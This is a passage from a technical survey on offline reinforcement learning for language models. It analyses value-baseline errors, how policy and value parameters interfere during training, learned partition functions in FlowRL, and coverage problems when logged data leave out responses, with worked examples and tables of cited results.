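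Cao and colleagues concentrate on the other route, with KL regularisation and a correct baseline. They do not learn the value. They use the average of $r-\tau\ell_\pi$ over several logged responses to the same prompt, which estimates $V^\pi$ directly and equals $V^*$ when the policy is optimal. For this method they prove a finite-sample guarantee. Suppose the data contain $n$ prompts with at least two responses each, and the policy class $\Pi$ is finite and contains $\pi^*$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy whose values of $r-\tau\ell_\pi$ vary least among responses to the same prompt. With probability at least $1-\zeta$, and up to a constant factor,

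$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;(H+B)\sqrt{\frac{(1+C)\,\log(|\Pi|/\zeta)}{n}}.$$

$H$ is the length of a response in tokens, and $B$ bounds the size of $\tau\ell_\pi$. $C$ is the largest $\chi^2$ divergence, summed over token positions, between any policy in the class and the data. The shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, but $C$ is finite only if the data cover every policy in the class, including bad ones, which is a very strong assumption for a language model. The guarantee doesn't cover DRO-V because the bound has no term for the error of a value network, and because single-trajectory data lack the second response required for the average.

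### Lowering the baseline on purpose

The imitation effect of a low value estimate can be useful. Cao and colleagues deliberately subtract a small constant $c$ from their averaged baseline, which in the notation above is a value error of $\delta=-c$. They show that this adds $c$ times the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the data to the update, which is the signed-imitation term described earlier. The added term keeps the policy close to responses in the data, so it works as a form of pessimism, the usual precaution in offline reinforcement learning against trusting estimates for actions with little data.

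With $m$ responses per prompt they choose $c=(m-1)/(2m\sqrt n)$. For any comparison policy $\pi$ that stays within a bounded divergence of the reference, the guarantee becomes

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}\chi^2(d^{\pi}_h\|d^{\mu}_h)+(H+B)^2\log\frac{N}{\zeta}\Big),$$

where $d^\pi_h$ and $d^\mu_h$ are the distributions of prefix and token at position $h$ under the policy and the data, and $N$ measures the size of the policy class. Coverage now matters only for the policy in the comparison. The optimal policy is no longer exactly stationary, but the shift shrinks with $n$, and the deviation shrinks with it.

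This version also assumes that the policy class contains the normalised geometric mixtures, over whole responses, of any two of its policies. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail for models that generate text token by token, and leave removing it as an open problem. So it is not clear that the theorem applies to actual language models.

The experiments are small but exact. A policy makes six left-or-right choices in a binary tree, with a reward of +1 for each preferred choice and −1 for each other choice. The reference policy chooses at random. The data policy takes the preferred choice 97% of the time, and the optimal policy at $\tau=0.4$ takes it 99.3% of the time. Each dataset has 128 groups of eight paths, and the table gives medians over 50 datasets. Regret is how far a policy's score falls below the optimal policy's score, which is about 4.35.

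| Baseline lowered by | Regret | Expected number of choices never seen in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.366 | 0.853 |
| 0.0039 | 0.0027 | 0.0033 |
| 0.0387 (the theorem's value) | 0.00024 | 0.00028 |
| 0.309 | 0.0041 | 0.00003 |
| 3.87 | 0.0425 | 0.000003 |
| Imitation only | 0.0574 | 0 |

Even a very small reduction cuts the regret by a factor of about 500. The failure in the first row comes from missing data rather than a wrong value. Many policies fit the observed paths perfectly, and some of them put a lot of probability on choices that the data never contain. A slight preference for the data breaks the tie between these policies. Further reduction only adds bias towards the data, and the regret rises back towards that of plain imitation.

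These conditions favour imitation, because the data policy is nearly optimal. In another test, Cao and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.6, where the optimal policy takes the non-preferred choice 22% of the time, and used data that contained it only 1% of the time. The shift then made almost no difference, with a regret of 0.782 without it and 0.769 with it. They tried only lower baselines, so their experiments did not test overestimated values, which did the most damage in the two-response example.

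### High baselines without a KL penalty

In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025), the main danger is overestimating the value. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method, which changes the log-probability of each response in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. Arnal and colleagues apply it to responses from another policy and treat the baseline $V$ as an adjustable setting. They prove that the policy improves when $V$ is below the data's mean reward, but the policy collapses when $V$ is above that mean.

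The reason is visible in a policy with one logit per response. Writing $\bar r$ for the mean reward under $\mu$, the expected update to the logit of response $y$ is proportional to

$$\mu(y|x)\,\big(r(x,y)-V\big)-\pi(y|x)\,(\bar r-V).$$

If $V<\bar r$, the second term limits any response whose probability has grown large, and several good responses can share the probability. If $V>\bar r$, the term changes sign, and the more probable a response already is, the more it gains, until one response has nearly all the probability. That response may be a poor one if its initial probability was far enough above the others'.

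The threshold is different in DRO because of the KL term. In the two-response example with equal numbers of A and B in the data, the mean reward is 0.5 and the soft value is 0.62. A value of 0.55 would be too high for Arnal and colleagues' method but slightly too low for DRO, where it would cause mild imitation. The consequences also differ, because the DRO loss contains the squared log-ratio, which grows without limit as the probability of a logged response goes to zero. A value that is too high therefore distorts the policy but cannot drive a logged response's probability to zero. Some of the self-reinforcing effect remains, and it makes the optimal policy a local maximum of the DRO loss when $\delta>\tau$.

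Cao and colleagues use the name asymmetric REINFORCE for their own lowered baseline, but they say their analysis depends on the KL term, which Arnal and colleagues discuss only as an extension. Neither paper's guarantee applies to the other's method, but a low baseline can be interpreted as imitation in both settings. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) derives this interpretation without a KL penalty by splitting the loss into ordinary REINFORCE and a term that imitates responses from an older version of the policy.

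Arnal and colleagues support their analysis with experiments on a simulated bandit problem and on language models fine-tuned for reasoning tasks. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports more mixed results. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, models trained with asymmetric REINFORCE solved an average of 48.4% of problems at the first attempt, against 46.4% for GRPO. GRPO is a widely used method whose baseline is the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. Asymmetric REINFORCE did much better on MATH500 (79.2% against 70.2%) and clearly better on GSM8K, but worse on the three sets from the American AMC and AIME competitions, including AIME 2025 (14.2% against 18.5%). The training responses came from older copies of the same model, so the distribution shift was milder than it would be with a log written by other models.

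## How policy and value parameters interfere during training

The previous section held the value estimate fixed. In DRO-V it changes along with the policy, and each network's update depends on the other's current output. Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, call the two sets of parameters "tightly coupled" and write that joint training often becomes unstable when the data differ from the policy. They give this as a reason to avoid a value network. Their claim about coupling is easy to check by differentiating the DRO loss twice.

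### Distribution shift creates the coupling

For a single prompt, the policy gradient is $-\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[e\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)]$. Inside the average, only the residual $e$ depends on the value parameters $\varphi$, and its derivative is $-\nabla_\varphi V_\varphi(x)$. Hence

$$\nabla_\varphi\nabla_\theta^{\top}\mathcal{L}=\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\nabla_\varphi V_\varphi(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\top}\big]=\tau\,\nabla_\varphi V_\varphi(x)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]\Big)^{\top}.$$

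Each entry of this matrix is the rate at which one policy parameter's gradient changes with one value parameter. Because the order of differentiation doesn't matter, it is also the rate at which that value parameter's gradient changes with the policy parameter. Richemond and colleagues do not compute the matrix, but it follows from differentiating their gradients once.

The average on the right is the same mean score that turned a fixed value error into a bias. It is zero when $\mu=\pi_\theta$, so a small change to the value has no effect on the expected policy gradient. When the two distributions differ, the average is generally nonzero, so distribution shift causes the policy and value networks to interfere even if they share no weights.

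For a policy with one logit per response, the mean score is $\mu(y|x)-\pi_\theta(y|x)$, so the coupling vanishes when the policy matches the data distribution $\mu$. If the reference policy generated the data, the coupling is zero at the start of training and appears as the policy improves. If a near-optimal model generated the data, the coupling is present from the start and fades as the policy improves. If the data came from an unrelated mixture of models, the coupling lasts throughout training.

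The full matrix averages over prompts, so contributions from different prompts can partly cancel. But within a prompt, the contributions cancel only on average over responses. If a prompt has one logged response, the update uses that response's score alone, which is almost never zero even if the current policy generated the response.

### What it does to simultaneous steps

DRO-V computes both gradients at the current parameters and then updates both networks. Since both networks descend the same loss, they can't cycle as two networks with opposed losses can, and small enough steps on the full dataset always reduce the loss. The coupling between them still slows training and lowers the largest safe learning rate.

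The two-response example from the previous section (rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, equal reference probabilities, $\tau=1$) illustrates this when the value is a free number and the policy has a single parameter, the difference between its two logits. At the optimum, where $\pi^*(A)=0.731$, the second derivative of the loss is 1 with respect to the value and $\mu(A)(1-\pi^*(A))^2+\mu(B)\pi^*(A)^2$ with respect to the policy parameter. The mixed derivative is $\mu(A)-\pi^*(A)$.

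Suppose the data are mostly bad, with $\mu(A)=0.1$. The policy's second derivative is then 0.488 and the mixed derivative is −0.631. Near the optimum, gradient descent is stable for learning rates up to 2 when training only the value, up to 4.1 when training only the policy, and up to 1.40 when training both. A learning rate of 1.7 is therefore stable for training either one if the other is already correct, but unstable for training both together.

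At a learning rate of 1, the policy takes about 4 steps to cut its remaining error to a tenth if the value is already $V^*$, but about 35 if the value is still learning. Joint learning is slower because the loss has a long, nearly flat valley along which the logit for A and the value rise together. Raising the logit makes the logged B responses less likely, and raising the value cancels almost all the effect on their residuals. The combined change therefore affects the loss mainly through the A responses, which make up a tenth of the data.

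A common measure of this problem is the condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest. The number of steps plain gradient descent needs grows roughly in proportion to it.

| | $\mu(A)=0.1$ | $\mu(A)=0.5$ | $\mu(A)=0.731$ | $\mu(A)=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed derivative at the optimum | −0.631 | −0.231 | 0 | 0.169 |
| Condition number with one learning rate | 22.6 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 11.8 |
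| Condition number with the best separate learning rates | 19.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Part of the difficulty is a mismatch of scale between the two networks, which separate learning rates remove, but they can't remove the coupling. They solve most of the problem when $\mu(A)=0.9$ but hardly help when $\mu(A)=0.1$. Even refitting the value function perfectly after every policy step would only reduce the 35 steps to about 24.

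DRO's Theorem 1 guarantees that the valley has a single lowest point when the data and the reference policy have the same support, but it doesn't constrain how flat the valley floor is. Real networks have millions of parameters and are trained with adaptive optimisers, so the numbers above don't apply to them, but the distinction between scale and coupling does.

### The value network's target moves

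The best-fitting value for a given policy, $V^{\pi}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[r-\tau\ell_\pi]$, changes as the policy does. Splitting the log-ratio into two divergences from the data gives

$$V^{\pi_\theta}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[r(x,y)]+\tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

At the start of training $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the bracket is zero, and the best value is the mean reward in the data. By the end it has to be $V^*$. In the two-response example, the distance depends heavily on who wrote the log:

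| | $\mu(A)=0.1$ | $\mu(A)=0.5$ | $\mu(A)=0.731$ | $\mu(A)=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best value at the start | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.900 |
| Best value at the end ($V^*$) | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Change | +0.520 | +0.120 | −0.111 | −0.280 |

The target rises when the data are closer to the reference policy than to the optimal one, and falls when they are closer to the optimal one. It may also reverse direction. With $\mu(A)=0.62$, it starts at 0.62, falls to 0.59 when the policy matches the data, and then returns to 0.62.

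This movement does no harm in itself. If the value equals $V^{\pi_\theta}$ at every step, the policy gradient is exactly the gradient of half the variance of $r-\tau\ell_\theta$ under $\mu$. The minimiser of that variance is still $\pi^*$ under the support condition of Theorem 1. Richemond and colleagues likewise describe the optimal policy as the result of optimising against $V^{\pi}$. So in the first column, a value of 0.10 gives the correct update direction for the untrained policy, even though it is 0.52 below $V^*$.

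The harm comes from lag. When the value differs from the best one for the current policy, the policy gradient gains an extra term,

$$\tau\,\big(V_\varphi(x)-V^{\pi_\theta}(x)\big)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big],$$

which acts like the bias from a fixed value error, except that the error is now relative to a moving target. The resulting push moves the target again. A value that lags below its target causes imitation, imitation reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi_\theta)$, and the target comes down to meet the value. The two can then agree with each other for a while, at a policy that is still far from optimal.

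Long responses could make lag worse, because the log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens. If the policy becomes 1% less likely to produce each token of a 200-token response, the log-ratio falls by 2. With $\tau=1$, if the log-ratios of all of a prompt's logged responses fall by this much, the target rises by 2, which is two standard deviations of DRO-V's scaled reward.

### One response per prompt leaves the split open

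The analysis so far applies to a loss averaged over many responses to a prompt, but a log of user ratings usually has only one response per prompt. For a single response with $r=1$ and $\tau=1$, the residual is $1-V-\ell_\theta$, which is zero whenever $V+\ell_\theta=1$. This includes the case where $V=1$ and the policy has not changed, the case where $V=0$ and the response's probability has risen by a factor of $e$, and every combination in between. The requirement that probabilities sum to one doesn't single out one of these solutions, because a typical response has a tiny probability and the rest of the distribution can easily supply the increase.

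Gradient descent picks a solution according to how fast each network learns. Starting from $V=0$ and an unchanged policy, both networks move in proportion to the same residual until it reaches zero, and the faster one accounts for more of the reward. If they reduce the residual at equal speed, $V$ ends at 0.5 and the response becomes 1.65 times as likely. If the value network is nine times as fast as the policy, the factor is only 1.11, and in the reverse case it is 2.46. These speeds depend on learning rates, architecture and $\tau$, none of which gives any information about $V^*$, which depends on responses missing from the log.

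Generalisation across prompts can help. Suppose two users ask about limescale in a kettle in slightly different words. One is told to use vinegar and taps thumbs-up, and the other is told to use bleach and taps thumbs-down. A value network that treats the two questions as nearly the same will predict about 0.5 for both. That leaves residuals of +0.5 and −0.5, so the policy learns to prefer vinegar. A value network flexible enough to memorise which wording earned which score leaves residuals of zero, so the policy learns nothing, even though the training loss is just as low.

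The DRO-V experiments tested this less severely than the term "single-trajectory" suggests. Each record has one response, but Faye and colleagues point out that UltraFeedback contains several scored responses to each prompt, and Richemond and colleagues note that their records can share a prompt. One value then has to fit several scores, which narrows the ambiguity considerably. A real log in which most prompts occur once would not have that advantage.

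### DRO-V's ablations

Richemond and colleagues ran their ablations on the smaller T5 model and measured each variant by its win rate against the SFT model. The ablations most relevant to interference vary the learning rates, either for both networks together or for the value network alone, with the policy's learning rate fixed at $10^{-4}$.

| Learning rate | $10^{-5}$ | $5\times10^{-5}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $5\times10^{-4}$ |
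|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and value together | 73.7% | 78.7% | 78.9% | 78.4% |
| Value only | 76.8% | 78.0% | 78.9% | 79.1% |

Richemond and colleagues conclude that performance is "very stable" within an order of magnitude of change in learning rate. Their results support this: the fastest value network's learning rate is 50 times that of the slowest, but their win rates differ by only 2.3 points. If a lagging value network often caused large errors in the policy, one would expect a much larger difference. The one clear drop, to 73.7%, occurs when both networks learn slowly, and undertraining within 40,000 steps could explain it.

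They also point to a small, steady improvement from learning the value faster than the policy. The direction fits the account of lag above, but the last step adds only 0.2 points (78.9% to 79.1%), and they give no error estimates for the ablations.

These runs do not rule out interference, because win rate measures it only indirectly. Each figure also comes from a run's best checkpoint, as in the main results, so a late failure would not show. The experiments used one dataset and a default $\tau$ of 1, and they did not vary the gap between the data and the policy, on which the coupling depends.

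The $1/\tau$ rescaling of the policy gradient has weaker support. Richemond and colleagues suspect that the loss is ill-conditioned, and the second derivatives are consistent with this. The value's curvature does not depend on $\tau$, while the policy's scales with $\tau^2$, so at $\tau=0.1$ the policy's curvature is 100 times smaller than at $\tau=1$. Dividing the policy gradient by $\tau$ reduces that factor to 10. Like any choice of separate learning rates, this corrects the scale but does not change the coupling between the policy and value parameters.

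They give no results with and without the rescaling. They argue that it must be all the more important because changing the value's learning rate had so little effect, but they ran that sweep at $\tau=1$, where the factor is 1 and changes nothing. The factor's effect may also depend on their optimiser, AdaFactor, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. If the factor is applied to the gradient before that step, as in the printed algorithm, it should mostly cancel. It would have its full effect only if it multiplied the learning rate.

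Changing $\tau$ affected the results more than changing any learning rate. DRO-V won 70.5% of comparisons at $\tau=0.1$, 78.9% at 1 and 76.6% at 5, while KTO won 63.5%, 61.9% and 67.5% at the same settings. A low $\tau$ moves $V^*$ further from the mean reward, makes the optimal policy more extreme and magnifies the effect of a given value error, so a learned value that tracks $V^*$ poorly would be expected to lower DRO-V's win rate at 0.1. Weak regularisation alone would be expected to do the same, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

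By far the largest effect came from putting the policy and the value in one network. These runs lasted 10,000 steps:

| | One value per batch | One value per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| One shared network | 57.6% | 55.5% |

When each prompt had its own value, sharing a network between the policy and the value function lowered the win rate against the SFT model by 21 points. The version with separate networks won 74.7% of direct comparisons with the shared one. Per-prompt values improved results when the networks were separate, but in the shared network they did slightly worse than a single value per batch, winning 45.2% of comparisons.

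This is strong evidence of interference, but a cruder kind than the mixed derivative describes. With shared parameters $\psi$, a record's update is proportional to

$$e_i\,\big(\nabla_\psi V_\psi(x_i)+\tau\,\nabla_\psi\log\pi_\psi(y_i|x_i)\big),$$

so every correction to the value directly changes the policy, even when $\mu=\pi_\psi$. The design was also an extreme form of sharing. Richemond and colleagues used the policy's logits as the value outputs, and those same logits determine the probability of every token. Many actor-critic systems instead share the body of a network and give the value its own output layer. The 21 points may overstate the cost of that milder arrangement, which these ablations did not include.

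### FlowRL and the learned partition function

The closest relative of DRO-V among recent systems comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which train a policy to produce objects with probability proportional to their reward. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, apply the idea to mathematical and coding problems. Their starting point is the trajectory balance loss,

$$\Big(\log Z_\varphi(x)+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}-\beta\,r(x,y)\Big)^2,$$

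where $Z_\varphi$ is a learned partition function. Setting $\beta=1/\tau$ and $V=\tau\log Z_\varphi$ turns it into the squared DRO residual divided by $\tau^2$. The derivations above therefore apply to it too.

FlowRL's training set-up is different, however. It generates eight fresh responses per prompt and rescales their rewards within each group to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It divides the log-ratio by the response length because summing over up to 8,000 tokens caused exploding gradients. It also weights each response by a clipped ratio of the response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older copy that generated it. The partition function is a randomly initialised three-layer network whose input is the average of the language model's hidden states over the prompt.

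When Zhu and colleagues removed the importance weights, a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 35.63% to 26.71%. Exact weights of this kind would make the mean score zero again, which would remove the coupling as well as the bias. The result shows that even a small gap between the policy and its data can substantially reduce accuracy under this loss. They did not ablate the learned $Z$, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop involves $Z$.

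Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), a group that includes two of FlowRL's authors, ran the missing ablation a year later in *GFlowRL*. They argue that a learned partition function suffers from a "learning-horizon mismatch" because the policy starts from a pretrained model and needs only modest changes, while $Z_\varphi$ starts from random weights and has the same few hundred steps to learn. To test whether $Z_\varphi$ learns anything useful, they replaced $\log Z_\varphi$ at each step with a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, chosen to match the learned network's outputs.

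| Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned $\log Z$ (FlowRL) | 35.63% | 48.39% |
| Random $\log Z$ | 36.19% | 44.73% |

At 7B, random values of $\log Z$ did as well on average as the learned network. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the learned function contributes little. Their 32B result is evidence against this, since the learned version was 3.7 points ahead. The 7B average also includes large differences that partly cancel out. Random $\log Z$ was 8 points better on the AMC 2023 problems and 5 points worse on Minerva. Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it is hard to know how much of either gap is noise.

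FlowRL's setup makes the 7B result less surprising. Its responses come from a recent copy of the policy, so the mean score is close to zero and a wrong $\log Z$ acts mostly like an ordinary baseline, adding noise but little bias. Rescaling the rewards within each group also removes most of what a value network would have to learn. The best $\log Z$ for the current policy is the mean scaled reward, which the rescaling makes zero on every prompt, minus an average log-ratio per token, which is small. With $\beta=15$, the reward term has a standard deviation of 15 within a group, so random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 change it little. None of this holds for DRO-V, whose rewards keep their differences between prompts and whose data come from other models.

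Two further results don't fit the view that $\log Z$ is unimportant. FOR, an earlier method that learns a single $\log Z$ for all prompts, reached only 29.53% with the same 7B model, and a variant labelled ConstantLogZ reached 25.34%, barely above the untrained model's 23.02%. If random values for $\log Z$ are good enough, it is unclear why a constant should fail, unless these methods differ from FlowRL in other ways.

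Liu and colleagues have stronger evidence that learning $\log Z$ is unstable than that it is useless. In a training log published by FlowRL's developers, the gradient norm exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps, starting at step 106. It never went above 6.2 for GRPO or for Liu and colleagues' method, which estimates $\log Z$ from each group of responses instead of learning it. Their method also clips large residuals, but that is not the main reason for the difference, because its mean gradient norm was still only 0.6 without clipping.

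It is less clear that the learned $Z$ caused the explosions. If its outputs had a standard deviation of about 1, they were too small to explain residuals of that size, though that summary could hide brief spikes. The gradient comparison also leaves out the run with random $\log Z$, which would have been the cleanest test. The run with the explosions also did not fail. Liu and colleagues list gradient clipping at a norm of 1 among their training settings, which would keep a huge gradient from producing a huge step.

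Liu and colleagues report that FlowRL did not converge in two harder settings. One was training models to elicit harmful responses from other models, where rewards are sparse and noisy. The other was training two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They attribute the failures to the learned $Z$. A mixture-of-experts model can use different parameters when generating a response than when training on it, so even fresh data can come from a slightly different policy. This mismatch makes the mixed derivative nonzero, but nobody has measured whether the derivative was large enough to matter.

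A partition function that learns too slowly can be given a higher learning rate than the policy, as GFlowNet implementations often do for $\log Z$. Zhu and colleagues state a single rate of $10^{-6}$, which is normal for fine-tuning a pretrained model but very low for a network with random weights. Neither their ablations nor those of Liu and colleagues vary the rate for $Z$ alone, so the closest thing to a test of this remedy is DRO-V's sweep of the value learning rate.

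## What happens when the data leave out responses

In the two-response example, the data contain both responses, so by Theorem 1 the DRO loss has a single minimum, and the only difficulty is reaching it. If the reference policy can produce responses that the data lack, the loss has many minima. The optimal policy is still one of them, but others are very bad policies with the same training loss.

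### A third response that nobody logged

Suppose there is a third response, C. The reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, A has reward 1, B has reward 0, and $\tau=1$. The log contains A and B but never C. The loss is zero when the residuals on A and B are both zero, which means

$$\pi(A)=0.4\,e^{1-V},\qquad \pi(B)=0.4\,e^{-V}.$$

These sum to $1.487\,e^{-V}$. In the proof of Theorem 1, the corresponding sum runs over all responses and must equal one, which fixes $V$. Here the sum only has to be at most one, because C can take the remaining probability, so any $V$ of at least $\log 1.487=0.397$ fits the data perfectly.

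| Learned value | 0.397 | 0.523 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.731 | 0.644 | 0.400 | 0.147 |
| Probability of B | 0.269 | 0.237 | 0.147 | 0.054 |
| Probability of C | 0 | 0.119 | 0.453 | 0.799 |
| Reward of C that would make this policy optimal | −∞ | 0 | 1.82 | 3.38 |

As the last row shows, each column is the exact optimum for some reward of C, so choosing a value of $V$ means guessing the reward of a response that nobody has judged. In every column A is $e$ times as likely as B. The two scores determine only this ratio, not the total probability of A and B.

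For a general prompt, the lower limit is

$$V(x)\;\ge\;\tau\log\sum_{y\in\operatorname{supp}\mu}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

If the data leave out several responses, the loss also doesn't depend on how the leftover probability is divided among them. All of it could go to an excellent answer or to gibberish.

The training loss shows when the value is below the limit, because positive residuals remain, but not when it is above. As shown in the previous sections, an overestimated value pushes the policy away from all the data. When the data leave out responses, the policy can move the displaced probability to them without increasing the loss. In the last column, the response with the good score has lost almost two thirds of its reference probability.

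The final policy depends on where training starts. Suppose the log is half A and half B, the policy has one logit per response, and the two learning rates are equal and small. Starting from the reference policy, gradient descent gives C a final probability of about 0.16 if $V$ starts at 0 and about 0.34 if $V$ starts at 3. The correct probability is 0.12 if C's reward is 0 and 0.27 if it is 1. If the data covered every response, more training would eventually remove the effect of a bad initial $V$, but here the effect is permanent.

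### Why this is the normal case for language

A language model's softmax gives every token some probability, so two models that sample without truncation can both produce any text up to the length limit, and Theorem 1's support condition formally holds. But the theorem concerns an average over all of $\mu$, while training uses a finite log that contains almost none of the possible responses.

A response of 100 tokens, each with a reference probability of about 0.37, has a total probability of $e^{-100}$. If it is the only logged response to its prompt and has reward 1, the lower limit on $V$ at $\tau=1$ is −99. A million different responses with the same probability and reward would raise the limit only to about −85. When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the soft value, so requiring probabilities to sum to one rules out almost no values of interest for $V$.

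One could restrict the value network to the range of the rewards, since $V^*$ can't lie outside it. This would exclude the last column of the table, but C could still have any probability from 0 to 0.45.

The remaining constraint is generalisation. A network that learns to favour one answer about vinegar will probably also favour similar answers that aren't in the log. This can help a great deal, but it depends on the architecture and the pretraining, and the loss doesn't ensure that the network extrapolates well. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) cites several studies in which offline methods moved probability to responses that weren't in the data.

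### The gap grows during training and with length

Training changes the policy while the log stays the same, so the logged responses become less typical of what the policy generates. The ratio $\pi/\mu$ for a response is a product of one factor per token, so small per-token changes compound quickly.

Suppose each token is an independent choice between two words. The data split them evenly, while the policy picks the first 60% of the time. For 200 tokens, a typical response from the policy is about 56 times as likely under the policy as under the data, and a typical logged response is about 59 times less likely under the policy than under the data. The policy's responses are therefore largely different from the logged ones, although the probabilities differ only slightly at each token. The average over the policy's responses of $\pi/\mu$, the ratio of a response's probability under the policy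 to its probability under the data, is even larger because a few responses have very large ratios. For $T$ tokens this average is $1.04^T$, or about 2,500 at 200 tokens and $10^{17}$ at 1,000. The error bound in DRO's Proposition 1 also contains $\pi/\mu$.

Online training would quickly correct the mistake in the three-response example. At $V=1$ the policy writes C 45% of the time, so C would soon be sampled and scored. If C received a reward of 0, its residual would be −1.82, and the update would lower both $V$ and the probability of C. Offline training never gets this signal, however often the policy would choose C.

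### What a small loss guarantees

Two short calculations show how much coverage a method like DRO-V needs. For any policy and any value, averaging the residual over the policy's own responses gives $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]=J(\pi)-V$. Averaging it over the optimal policy's responses gives $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e]=V^*-V+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$. Since $J(\pi^*)=V^*$, subtracting one from the other removes the learned value:

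$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi).$$

The KL term can only help. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality converts the other two averages into averages over the data:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\Big(\sqrt{\kappa(\pi^*)}+\sqrt{\kappa(\pi)}\Big)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2]},\qquad \kappa(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\Big].$$

This bound follows directly from Richemond and colleagues' loss, although they don't give it. The coverage coefficient $\kappa(\pi)$ equals $1+\chi^2(\pi\|\mu)$. It is 1 when the data come from $\pi$ and infinite when $\pi$ can produce a response that $\mu$ cannot. A small average loss over $\mu$ therefore guarantees a good policy if the data cover both the optimal policy and the learned one.

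Single-policy coverage means that the data cover the optimal policy, or another policy good enough to be worth matching, which requires the dataset to contain good answers. The learned policy is unknown until training ends, so a guarantee given in advance has to assume that the data cover every policy the network could represent. This is called full, or all-policy, coverage, and no language dataset comes close to it. To need only single-policy coverage, an algorithm must avoid policies that the data cover badly, and the plain DRO loss has no term that does this.

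Coverage can also hold in a weaker sense. Agarwal and colleagues assume that, for any policy in the class, the error in the centred log-probabilities measured on the optimal policy's responses is at most a constant times the error measured on the data. If the log-probabilities are linear in some features, the data can satisfy this without containing the optimal policy's responses, as long as they contain the relevant features. This is the realistic hope for language models, although it is hard to verify. Their bound on the policy error is also tighter when the loss has more curvature, which favours squared losses over logistic ones. This is mildly encouraging for DRO, but their analysis covers preference losses and has no value function.

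### When a KL penalty is too weak

Most of the theory about missing responses concerns preference data, where $V^*$ cancels. The errors are therefore in a reward model, either a separate network or the one implied by the policy's log-ratios. These results apply to DRO-V by analogy, because it too has no information about the reward of an unseen response. They do not cover errors in a value network.

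Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty allows too much movement towards such responses. They assume that the reference policy wrote the data, and they construct an example with four responses. For a log of ten comparisons, it looks like this:

| | Safe | Rare and good | Rare and bad | Common and bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
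| True reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

About 12% of such logs contain neither rare response. The true rewards then fit the data no better than a version with the rewards of the two rare responses swapped. If the learner happens to adopt the swapped version, DPO with a penalty weight of 0.1 gives the rare bad response a probability of 0.94 and the safe response 0.06. The resulting policy has a mean reward of 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference policy.

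Huang and colleagues' remedy, $\chi^2$-preference optimization (χPO), adds a $\chi^2$ penalty to the KL one. In the code this is a small change to DPO, which replaces the logarithm of the ratio $z=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with

$$\phi(z)=z+\log z,$$

and clips the resulting differences. With the same wrong rewards and the same penalty weight of 0.1, χPO gives the safe response 0.72 and the rare bad one 0.26, for a mean reward of 0.36. For rewards between 0 and $R$ and penalty weight $\beta$, a KL penalty lets the optimal policy multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. With the added $\chi^2$ term the limit is about $1+R/\beta$. At $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these are 22,000 and 11.

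DPO could use a larger $\beta$, but Huang and colleagues show that $\beta$ would need to be at least about $1/(2\log n)$ for $n$ comparisons. This bound shrinks so slowly that even a large dataset would require a penalty strong enough to keep the policy away from good responses. For χPO, $\beta$ can shrink as $1/\sqrt n$. At a million comparisons, $1/(2\log n)$ is about 0.036 and $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.001.

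The $\chi^2$ penalty works because it matches the way errors transfer. If a reward model has root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ on the data, its average error on a policy's responses is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{\kappa(\pi)}$, by the same inequality as before. A penalty of $\beta\kappa(\pi)$ offsets this error, since

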